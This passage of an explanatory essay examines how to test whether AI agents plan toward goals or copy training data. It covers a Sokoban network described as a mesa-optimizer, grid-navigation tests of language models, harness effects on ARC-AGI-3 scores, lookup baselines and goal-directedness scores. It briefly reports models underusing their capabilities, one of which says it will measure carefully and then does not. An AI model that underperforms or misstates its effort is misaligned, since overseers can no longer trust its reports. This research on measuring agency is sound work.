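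This is strong evidence against direct fit, the view that the network relies on similar training examples. No training level contained a route across a 40×40 board, and multiplying weights by 1.2 adds no examples. The multiplication could help only if the network already had a method that works at that size but was losing the signal along the way.

Yet if a tester had blocked a route on a large board and left only a long detour, the network would probably have failed, and the tester might have concluded that the network had memorised small boards.

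### How new was the wall?

The added wall was familiar in some respects, but its appearance during the level was new, because walls never appear mid-level in ordinary Sokoban. In the notation for tasks, "wall on this square from move 1 onwards" therefore has no counterpart in training. The handmade board as a whole was almost certainly new too, though this means little because nearly every test board is.

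The new wall created familiar local patterns. Every training level has a wall next to a box or an open square. Planned paths that run into walls are probably just as common, since the network tries such paths whenever it searches. The input to any single filter may therefore not have been unusual.

The rules did not change, since a wall that appears late blocks boxes exactly as other walls do. Even the closing of an open square had a near equivalent in training, where the agent could block an open route by pushing a box into it, although the agent does not cause the added walls.

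The detour is therefore evidence against a route fixed at the start of the level or a stored response that requires the whole board to match. The agent could still have used a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets around walls. It had practised making such connections in every level, so the obstacle, described this way, was hardly new.

Examining the network's mechanism reveals, at least in large part, what it computes when it meets a wall, which no measure of the wall's novelty could do. Taufeeque and colleagues identify competing paths, the values that decide between them and the negative values that eliminate a blocked path. These findings would be evidence of planning even if the agent had met the same wall many times in training.

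The mechanism also supports predictions that a novelty score can't. Detours should fail when they are too long for the signal or when the agent has too little time, even if every part of the board is familiar. The agent should also tend to keep a finished route after a better one opens.

The account is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. In 2024 they had concluded, with low confidence, that this network did not search by comparing plans, partly because they could not find a value for each plan. They later found that the strength of the path activations works like such a value. Failing to find a search inside a network is therefore fairly weak evidence that there isn't one.

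### Planning towards what?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. The term is reasonable if having a goal means building routes to a certain end and rebuilding them when something blocks them. The network's routes end at targets because its first filters start paths there, and adding a wall changes a route without changing where it ends.

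The agent's goal is harder to identify. The network stores no preference for short routes, and it took the route of 13 squares over the route of 7 when the researchers gave both the same distance to finish. But training did reward short routes, and someone who watched the agent take them in hundreds of levels would naturally think that it valued them. Consistent behaviour can thus suggest a goal that the system does not represent anywhere.

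Bush and colleagues' network also forms plans on boards with no agent to push the boxes, which shows that the planning process can run without an agent to carry out the plan. This could mean that the network connects boxes to targets by reflex, whether or not the boxes can be moved. It need not mean that, since people also solve chess problems in newspapers without being able to move the pieces.

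The wall tests can't settle this because they left the targets where they were. A more direct test would move a target after the agent had finished planning. If the agent replanned towards the new position, that would support the view that the target's current position guides its plans. If it kept pushing the box to the old position, it might be finishing a route it had marked as complete, as it seems to do when a gap opens.

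## Judging language-model agents trained on web-scale text

Bush and colleagues knew which game their agent had trained on, so they could be fairly sure that it had never met a wall that appeared mid-level. Nobody can be this sure about a language model, because its developers train it on a large part of the public web, and nobody can list all the obstacles in so much text. That text includes solved mazes, game walkthroughs, notices about closed roads and the source code of route planners.

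A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a description of the current situation, carries out the action the model writes in reply, and repeats this until the task ends. Descriptions of detours in the training text may prepare such an agent as well as practice would, and they can apply to more situations. For example, the advice "if the way is blocked, go back to the last junction and try another exit" applies to every maze, not only to the one wall where an agent has practised turning round.

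The more specific the training text was, the more this weakens a detour as evidence. Suppose an agent in a simulated town finds a bridge closed and takes the ferry. If its training text included a guide to this town that advised taking the ferry when the bridge is closed, the agent may only be repeating the guide. If the text included only general explanations of how to search for a route, the agent still had to plan by applying the method to this town and this destination, and it doesn't matter much where the model learned the method. The advice about junctions is a harder case, because an agent can follow it without knowing where the exit is. But such an agent would try the paths at each junction in no particular order, which would usually show in the number of steps it took.

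### Searching the training text

A few developers publish their training text, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. The institute's tool OLMoTrace finds passages in that text that match a model's output word for word. A tester could search the text for the blocked maze before the test, and afterwards check whether the agent's explanation of its detour repeats an existing walkthrough. But most developers keep their training text private. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of GPT-OSS-20B but not the text it trained on.

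Even when the training text is openly available, a word-for-word search can miss many copies of a maze. Suppose people draw mazes with any of ten characters for walls and any of the other nine for open cells, in any of eight orientations (four rotations, each with its mirror image). The same maze then has 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 written forms, and a search for one misses the other 719. A better program would convert every grid to a standard form before comparing it with the test maze, but it would still miss a paragraph that describes the same detour in words.

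Keeping the test items secret doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model's training data can contain a good deal about a type of puzzle without including the particular puzzle in the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a yearly competition in abstract puzzles, ties the performance of leading models to "knowledge coverage" and describes new forms of benchmark contamination, the leaking of test material into training.

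### Grids made for the test

The alternative is to build an obstacle that can't have been in the training text, such as one based on something that didn't exist when the text was collected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. No walkthrough of that challenge could have been in its training text. But the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the first one for years.

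Another way is to generate layouts at random. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. They generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the agent ten times on each grid. The model received the whole grid as text, one token per cell, and chose one move at a time.

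The share of moves that lay on a shortest route to the goal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. The second drop probably overstates how much walls reduce the agent's skill. Random moves would be right up to half the time in an open grid, where two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, but only a quarter of the time in a maze without loops, where only one move is right. A single wrong turn in a maze can also count as several errors, because each further step into the dead end is another wrong move.

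Grids with densities from 0.2 to 0.8 matter most for detours because they may have another route to the goal. A maze without loops has only one route between any two cells, so blocking that route makes the goal unreachable. Accuracy on the grids in this middle range was between 94.5% and 84.4%.

The agent performed well on layouts that were almost certainly new, but this wasn't a blocked-path test. The agent had no usual route in these grids, and the text gave it the position of every wall before its first move. A rule that turns layouts into routes would produce the same result. The time limit would also be too strict for a test with a hidden closure. Each run was limited to 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, so an agent with a 20-step route had 30 steps. If it walked six steps into a dead end and six back, it could no longer reach the goal in time.

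### The same grid in a mirror

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them (turned rows into columns) or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on anything they measured.

A small maze shows what the changes do:

```
S . #
# . .
# # G
```

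The table compares each changed version with this original, cell by cell and move by move.

| Version | Route | Cells that differ | Moves that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right, down, right, down | – | – |
| Reflected left to right | Left, down, left, down | 6 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Rotated clockwise | Down, left, down, left | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Transposed | Down, right, down, right | 4 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
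| Start and goal swapped | Up, left, up, left | 2 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

The reflected maze is a new input. Most of its characters have moved, so a search for the original text would not find it. But the start, goal and walls have the same relation to one another, and the route is the same with left and right swapped.

If an agent does equally well on a maze and its transpose, in which rows become columns, it is probably not recalling a particular text and the moves that went with it. Equal performance also counts against rules that depend on direction. A language model might use such rules because neighbouring cells in a row are next to each other in the text, while neighbouring cells in a column are a whole row apart. Swapping start and goal is the best test of copying from similar text, since it changes only two cells but reverses the whole route.

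However, any explanation that depends only on the maze's structure also predicts success in the mirror version. For example, the rule "head for the goal and turn back at walls" works equally well in both. Passing therefore shows that the obstacle's appearance didn't matter, but it doesn't show that the obstacle was new in any deeper sense.

The statistical test could also miss a directional bias. An agent that reaches the goal only when the goal is to the right of the start would succeed on about half of randomly generated grids. Reflecting the grids would swap its successes and failures but leave its average the same. Arghal and colleagues compared each grid with its changed version using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences lean towards gains or losses. Here the gains and losses would cancel, so the test would find no significant difference. If their grid generator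 had no directional bias, as seems likely, the lack of significant differences is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored direction. A better test would be whether the agent's results on a grid and its reflection differ more than two sets of runs on the same grid do. Ten runs per grid would allow at least a rough version of this comparison.

Reflection is more useful when the original may have been in the training text, as with a maze from a published benchmark. If the agent does clearly worse on the mirror images of such mazes, memory probably helped it on the originals. A tester can check this without access to the training text.

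### Keys that open nothing

Training text can also affect an agent in ways unrelated to routes. In one set of grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a locked door across the path and a key elsewhere. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

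The effect is plausible but smaller than the 75% suggests. The agent's accuracy in these grids was 97.2%, so only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. The agent also picked up the key automatically when it stepped on the key's cell, so it could collect a key on a shortest route without being attracted to it.

In a second experiment, the agent had a choice of two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would take that route about half the time. It succeeded slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, the difference is four runs and could easily be chance.

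In a blocked-path test, the agent may take the longer route because a key there attracts it, and the tester may mistake this for a detour. More generally, any object that often appears in stories and games may have associations that nobody thought to list.

### What the model encodes about the grid

Examining a model's activations might help separate the stated goal from such associations. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best classifiers identified around 70% of cells correctly and located the goal to within about two cells on average, but they recovered walls less reliably. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

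This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban agent. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the model was probably using information that the classifiers missed. That is unsurprising, since the grid stays in the prompt and the model can use it at every step. In preliminary tests, replacing activations changed the agent's choice of move only when they were replaced at all layers at once.

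They also tried hiding the grid behind fog that cleared as the agent approached, which is closer to discovering a closed corridor. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and walked back towards dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but still headed for known dead ends. In their written reasoning, the models concentrated on the next step and rarely considered earlier moves. The researchers suspect training had included few similar problems. They did not measure how often these mistakes happened. Newer models do well in games that require exploration, so the failure may not have lasted.

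### A recorded route with a closed passage

A tester can supply the agent with routes instead of trying to work out which ones the training text described. Tang and colleagues do this in their warehouse experiments by putting records of expert trips into the prompt. Nobody knows everything the underlying model learned in training, but the tester knows exactly which routes the agent received for this warehouse and can close a passage on one of them.

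The table gives the results with four recorded trips per task, from a start that none of those trips had used.

| Memory of past trips | Success, passage open | Success, passage closed | Tried the closed cell | Success after trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 10.0% | 64.7% | 11.8% |
| Entire recorded trips | 48.0% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 30.5% |
| Best-matching part of a trip | 66.0% | 37.0% | 63.3% | 29.6% |
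| Written summary of the warehouse | 44.0% | 17.3% | 80.3% | 15.3% |
| General navigation advice | 17.0% | 4.3% | 59.0% | 6.3% |

The fourth column shows how often agents tried the closed cell, which is poor evidence that they followed an outdated memory of the route unless the rate is well above that of an agent with no memory of past trips. The agent with no memory tried the cell in 64.7% of runs, more often than the one with the best-matching part of a trip. The closed passage was on a near-optimal route, and an agent that wanders for up to 200 steps has many chances to run into it. Only the agent with the written summary tried the cell much more often than the agent with no memory.

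In the last column, agents recovered from the closure in about 30% of runs with either kind of recorded trip. Many of the other runs might have failed anyway, because these agents failed in 52% and 34% of runs even with the passage open.

Not all the successes were detours after a collision. With entire recorded trips, the agent succeeded in 28 of every 100 runs, and in about 22 of those (71.0% × 30.5% of all runs) it had first tried the closed cell. With the best-matching part of a trip, it had done so in only about 19 of 37 successes. In the other 18, it may have noticed the obstruction through its camera and gone round, or it may have been on another route all along. The runs with the passage open could help tell these apart, because they show whether the agent would normally have used that passage.

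Success also depended heavily on the task. With the best-matching part of a trip, closing the passage reduced success from 93% to 67% in the simplest searches, and from 93% to 23% in tasks where the agent had to visit one object, then another, and return to the first.

These failures are weak evidence about whether the agent had a goal. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning and limited each answer to 30 tokens, which left it almost no room to work out a new route. The Sokoban agents needed extra computation for difficult detours, and a language model may well need it too.

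More recent models have done better on an easier problem. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a simulation from November 2026 in which nine language models controlled a humanoid robot by writing code. All nine earned full marks for steering it round packages in a warehouse, in layouts they had not seen before. However, each model had five practice runs per task, and going round a package is much easier than replacing a route that no longer exists.

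### Games without instructions

Chollet's stricter standard, that a task should be new to the developers as well as the system, is hard to meet with mazes, since every developer knows about them. The foundation behind the ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026 as an attempt to meet this standard with games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without being told the rules or the aim. It has to experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan. People can solve all the games.

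The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so an agent that finds its way by trial and error scores lower than one that works out the route. This makes the score useful for studying planning.

ARC Prize argues that its hidden set of games prevents memorisation. This is convincing for individual games but less so for the type of game, because 25 examples are public and developers can practise on them or build more like them. OpenAI reports a score of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 on the standard setup. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led on that setup with 81.2%. Better general reasoning or practice on similar games could explain the improvement, and the scores alone cannot distinguish between them.

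Some evidence suggests that the games were new in more than appearance. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the first ARC benchmark and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The first two benchmarks consist of static puzzles, and whatever helped the model solve them was not enough for games it had to explore.

### One model, two scores

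In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games. Each set used a different harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. With the standard harness, the model must select what to record in notes, and only those notes carry over as the game proceeds. The other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

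| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings; at maximum effort, the difference is 35.9 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter without reasoning effort beat the standard harness with maximum effort by 34 points. A model that does little private reasoning has little of it to save, so much of the gain may have come from keeping a better record of the game.

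OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra show a gap in the same direction. ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it gives every provider's model the same conditions, as The Decoder also notes.

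The adapter contains no information about the games and only gives the model access to its own earlier work, so the model must have worked out the rules itself. But without that access, the same weights scored more than a third lower. Whether GPT-6 Astra can solve these games therefore depends on the harness.

Newer models also score higher with an adapter than without one, though the size of the gap varies. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with one and 49.8% without. The harness can also change which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra tops the leaderboard with its 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness.

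An agent can only avoid a closed corridor if it remembers the closure. Suppose it hits a wall at move 40, turns back, and walks into the same wall at move 60. If the harness has dropped move 40 from its history, the second collision doesn't show that the agent has no goal or can't plan. Repeating the test with a harness that keeps the full history would show whether the missing history was the cause. If the agent then makes the detour, the evidence of a goal applies to the model together with its memory, and might not apply to a product that uses the same model without that memory.

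Some harnesses also make planning easier to examine. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in one that let it write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The training text surely contains many maze-solving programs, so writing one isn't evidence of originality. But a tester can read such a program, find where it stores the destination and the walls, and change either one to see whether the route changes.

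## Building the test and weighing a successful detour

Few systems write out a navigation program that a tester can read, so the tester usually has to judge from behaviour, and the design of the test limits what a detour can show. Suppose an agent has learned to reach the exit of a maze by a usual route, and the tester has all the agent's training mazes on disk. The tester should take these steps in order, because choices made after seeing the results tend to favour one answer.

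1. Name the rival explanation, for example that the agent copies its action from the most similar training situation.
2. List the task factors on which the rival depends, such as the positions of the wall, the exit and the agent, and record which combinations occurred in training.
3. Choose obstacles on which the rival should fail, and fix the number of obstacles and runs.
4. Use a search program to confirm that each blocked maze has another route. Allow enough time to walk into the closure and back, and check on other mazes that the agent can follow routes of that length.
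5. Run two controls, one with the usual route open and one with a wall where training often had one. The detours round the familiar and the new wall should be equally long.
6. Add mazes where a shortcut opens and mazes where the exit moves, because the rivals disagree about these changes. Include some changes after which the usual route is still best.
7. Run a lookup baseline on every maze.
8. Plot success against distance from the training data for both the agent and the baseline, and report first attempts separately.

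The familiar wall in step 5 is easy to leave out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent reaches the exit in 98% of open mazes, 90% of mazes with a familiar wall and 60% of mazes with a new wall. Of the 38-percentage-point drop between open mazes and mazes with a new wall, 8 points come from having to make a detour at all. Without the familiar wall, the whole drop would seem to come from novelty.

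The controls should also match the way the experimenter intervenes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recalls the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's breathing. Software can give similar cues. If the program pauses or prints a new list of legal moves only when a wall appears, the agent may respond to the interruption rather than the wall. The tester can cause the same interruption in the open control by adding a wall in an irrelevant corner.

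### Building a lookup baseline

A weak baseline makes any agent look impressive. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a strong one for a simulated robot arm. They stored 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tasks as about 137,000 separate moments, each with the actions that followed it. The baseline then works as follows:

1. It encodes the current camera images with a standard image network and compares them with the stored moments, along with the instruction, the arm's position, the time and recent history.
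2. It picks the 13 closest moments, with no more than one from any demonstration.
3. It averages the actions that followed them. A moment at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

This baseline, which requires no policy training, succeeded in 91.7% of standard tests. On 420 variants with changes such as a different camera angle or background, it succeeded in 82.4%, a higher rate than seven of the nine trained robot models in the comparison. Grachev and colleagues recommend reporting such baselines alongside a model's results. They also note that the variants mostly leave the solution path unchanged, so the high scores don't show that copying can find a new route.

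The encoding makes a large difference. With raw 16×16-pixel images, the baseline's success in the standard tests fell to 57.2%. In one group of ten tasks with several small objects in the scene, it fell from 99.8% to zero. A tester who had tried only raw pixels would have concluded that copying could not solve those tasks. Using only the closest moment also reduced overall success, to 78.6%, and using a tenth of the demonstrations reduced it to 77.4%. The tester should try several encodings and numbers of neighbours, tune them on mazes outside the test, and use the best version as the baseline.

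Averaging the neighbours' actions is a bad idea at a junction. If half of them pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average action leads into the pillar. A baseline for mazes should use a majority vote instead.

This method fails at some tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that a nearest-neighbour policy succeeded in only 12% of attempts at Tool-Hang, a robot task that requires precise contact. Trained policies did far better, which is good evidence that they were not just averaging stored actions. But some of them were trained by regression to predict actions directly from observations, so outperforming the nearest-neighbour policy is not by itself evidence of planning.

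The tester can also check whether the detour itself is a copy. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, propose the score

S = 1 − d(path, nearest) / d(nearest, second nearest),

where d is the average distance between two paths, and "nearest" and "second nearest" are the training paths most similar to the new one. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two scores 0.5. They trained a robot to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between those places, the robot closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. Even when they showed it a picture of a cat or a dog, it produced a movement very close to one from training.

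If the maze has several ways round the wall, a score near 1 for a detour suggests a stored route. If there is only one way round, a planner has to take it too, so the score can't distinguish planning from copying.

### Success at different distances

A single pass or fail result doesn't show how an agent's success rate changes as obstacles become less familiar. The distance measure in step 8 should be the one the lookup baseline uses, because that measure determines where copying should fail. The table gives invented success rates for two agents on obstacles at three distances.

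| | Near training | Middle | Far from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup baseline | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Agent A | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| Agent B | 97% | 58% | 11% |

If the tester used only one obstacle, close to the training data, both agents would probably pass. Agent B gets round more than half of all the obstacles, but its success rate falls with distance from the training data much as the baseline's does, so copying explains its results fairly well. Copying does not explain Agent A's success on distant obstacles, although a general habit such as "turn back and take the next corridor" still might.

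Obstacles far from the training data may also be harder, and the performance of a planner that can search only a few steps ahead would then decline in the same way as Agent B's. Besides the effects of grid size and walls, Arghal and colleagues found that distance to the goal reduced their agent's accuracy, mainly on the larger grids. The tester should keep grid size, walls, distance to the goal and detour length similar across the columns.

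### Turning a success into odds

How far a success should change the tester's mind depends on how well each explanation predicted it. Bayes' rule says that

odds after = odds before × P(success given planning) / P(success given the rival).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, suppose planning predicts success on 95% of obstacles and the lookup baseline succeeds on 80%. One success then favours planning by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. On a set of obstacles where the baseline succeeds only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1.

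If the tester starts with a 20% probability for planning and 80% for lookup, a success on the easier obstacle raises the probability of planning to about 23%, while a success on the harder one raises it to about 83%.

A failure on the easier obstacle is more informative than a success. A planner would be expected to fail 5% of the time and the baseline 20%, so failure favours the baseline by 4 to 1. This assumes the planner can find the detour. If the harder detour is so long that a planner of this kind would find it only 60% of the time, success still favours planning by 12 to 1, but failure favours the baseline by only about 2.4 to 1.

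Ten successes on the harder obstacles may not be overwhelming evidence, because the obstacles are similar and so the results are not independent. If they were independent, their ratios would multiply. The combined ratio would then be roughly 19 to the tenth power, or about 6 trillion to 1, rather than the 190 to 1 that comes from adding them.

Suppose the ten mazes differ only in where a wall stands along the same corridor. The 5% might be the probability that training contained a detour round that corridor which works in all ten mazes. An agent that copies would then either solve all ten or fail all ten, so its probability of ten successes is still 5%, the same as for one. If a planner that can solve one of these mazes can solve them all, its probability also stays at 95%, and ten successes favour planning over copying by 19 to 1, the same as one success does.

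Most real cases fall in between. Suppose there is a 2% chance that training contained one detour that fits all ten mazes, and that the copying baseline otherwise succeeds or fails independently on each. Ten successes then have a probability of at least 2% under copying, so they can't favour planning over copying by more than 50 to 1, and adding more mazes that the same detour fits won't raise that limit. Varying the corridor, the exit and the kind of closure gives stronger evidence, because copying would then require several memorised detours. Repeated runs in the same maze mostly show how consistent the agent is.

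If the tester runs a particular baseline on the actual obstacle and it fails, the 5% no longer describes that baseline and has to cover versions the tester didn't try, such as one with a better encoding. The raw-pixel results are a good reason not to set this probability too low.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) applies Bayes' rule to whole paths through a small grid with four balloons. Its "agents" head for a balloon and sometimes make random mistakes. Its "devices" choose each move based on the previous move and the kind of cell in front of them. The reported likelihoods favour the agent explanation by about 940 to 1 for a path straight to one balloon, and by about 98,000 to 1 for a path that takes 66 steps to another balloon when 36 would have been enough. The second balloon was hard to reach, which more than made up for the wasted steps, so even an inefficient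 detour can be strong evidence for an agent.

These ratios compare agents only with devices that react to the cell in front of them and have no information about their own position. The comparison therefore leaves out a cached policy, which stores an action for each cell. If training had shaped such a policy to reach the first balloon, it would predict the straight path as well as an agent would.

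### Verdicts by kind of novelty

The next table assumes that the agent succeeded on its first attempt and that the controls worked. The last column gives a check that would help rule out an explanation the success leaves open.

| What was new | What success supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | The agent is not copying its response to an identical input. There is almost no evidence of a goal. | Whether training contained the same closure with a different appearance |
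| Internal representation, at several layers | The agent does more than copy the nearest situation at those layers. | Whether a general habit, such as turning back at walls, would also succeed |
| Combination of factors | The agent does not need practice with that exact combination. This is fair evidence of planning if separate habits would lead it the wrong way. | Whether it uses a new shortcut and follows a moved exit |
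| Rule | The agent can cope with a constraint that it has not practised. This is strong evidence of planning only if chance and built-in responses would rarely succeed. | How many attempts it needs compared with an agent that moves at random |

A later row is not always stronger evidence than an earlier one, as the moved block in Tolman and Honzik's maze illustrates.

### Misleading successes

A tester can mistake a familiar wall in a new colour for a new obstacle. If a lookup baseline with a suitable encoding succeeds about as often as the agent, that suggests this mistake. The result is still evidence that the agent tolerates new colours, but the tester should choose another wall for the detour test.

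Default behaviour can also produce a detour. Orseau and colleagues include a path on which the system follows the walls, and their calculation favours describing the system as a device by more than 10 million to 1. In a suitable maze, the same habit would take it round a closed corridor and out of the exit. The open control can reveal this, because an agent that takes the long corridor in 90% of open mazes has hardly changed its behaviour when it takes that corridor after a closure. Moving the exit is another check, because a wall-follower will keep to the same path until it happens to reach the exit.

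Choosing obstacles after seeing the results is harder to spot from a finished report. Summerfield and colleagues describe how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s taught apes to sign and wrote down their most impressive feats. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but the researchers did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. He also considered that the animals might have been producing signs almost at random until they got food or tickles.

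A similar selection of mazes would be misleading. If an agent gets round each obstacle by luck 5% of the time, and its results are independent, a tester who tries 40 obstacles has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. A paper that shows only a maze where it succeeded will make the agent look clever. The warning signs are a missing count of failures and a success rate that falls on a fresh set of obstacles from the same generator. Fixing the list in step 3 and reporting every result prevents the problem.

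### Failures caused by inability

A failed detour may mean only that the agent couldn't carry it out. The Manhattan taxi models often lost track of their position, and the Sokoban agent sometimes needed more time to compute. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to take such limits into account. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

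GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

R_actual is the system's average score on the task, R_random is the average score of random choices, and R_capable is the average score the system would get if it fully used its capabilities. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, even if it often fails the task.

Estimating R_capable is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with toy blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks when the models could measure block heights only imprecisely. They first asked each model to estimate the height of one block, with as many measurements as it wanted, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well the model would choose the two blocks if it measured just as carefully in the full task, and compared this with its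 actual performance.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not fully use their capabilities, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1.

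The score differed from success at the task. Those two models scored very highly on a task that required both planning and building, although no model did that task perfectly. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others at the combined task, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level expected from its capabilities. All these models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

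In a separate test, the researchers knocked down each model's tower partway through and recorded how high the model built afterwards. This is close to a blocked-path test, except that the model can try the same approach again. Apart from the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order as they did on the main scores.

The measure is easy to adapt to a maze. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent notices a new closure 90% of the time, finds a route on a map with the closure marked 60% of the time, and follows a given route of that length 75% of the time. If these abilities are independent, it should complete the detour in 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.75, or about 40%, of runs. Suppose also that random moves succeed in 5% of runs. If the agent succeeds in 38%, GD is about 0.93, and inability explains nearly all its failures. If it succeeds in 15%, GD is about 0.28, and something besides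 inability is also causing failures.

That need not mean the agent lacks a goal. It may not have understood how to combine the steps, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a possible source of error. They also tested whether longer conversations alone made the Gemini models perform worse, and found that length did not fully explain the drop. A maze tester can check for the same effect by asking the agent to perform the steps one after another in a single run.

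A score near 1 does not show that the agent plans. A system that only copies stored actions would also score 1 if it copied as well in the full task as in the separate steps. The tester therefore still needs the lookup baseline to interpret successes, although the measure does help with interpreting failures.

The baseline can also show where a failure arises. When Grachev and colleagues ran their baseline on the internal representations of one fine-tuned robot model, it succeeded in 74.0% of the altered tests, while the full model succeeded in 25.7%. The representations contained enough information to choose good actions in many tests that the model failed. A similar result in a maze would suggest that the agent had registered the wall but failed to use that information to choose the right move.

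### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that such measures show only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. If they are right, a tester who finds planning 19 times as good an explanation as copying has learned how those two models of the agent compare, but has not discovered a goal inside it.

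Rajcic and Søgaard's simplest examples involve a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so a tester can't distinguish random walking from the best possible search. If a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls in the mouse whichever way it goes, random and purposeful movement again look the same. A tester can handle both cases by checking that some paths reach the exit and others don't. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think the approach of Everitt and colleagues could, in theory, deal with such cases.

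Their argument about how to specify a goal is much harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, if the exit in every maze is green and in the top right corner, a detour to it fits the goals "reach the exit", "reach something green" and "reach the top right corner" equally well. Moving the green exit to another corner tests whether the goal is the corner, and painting it red tests whether the goal is something green. But the tester can always think of a finer distinction, such as whether the agent wants to reach the exit or to end the run, so experiments can eliminate some descriptions but never leave exactly one.

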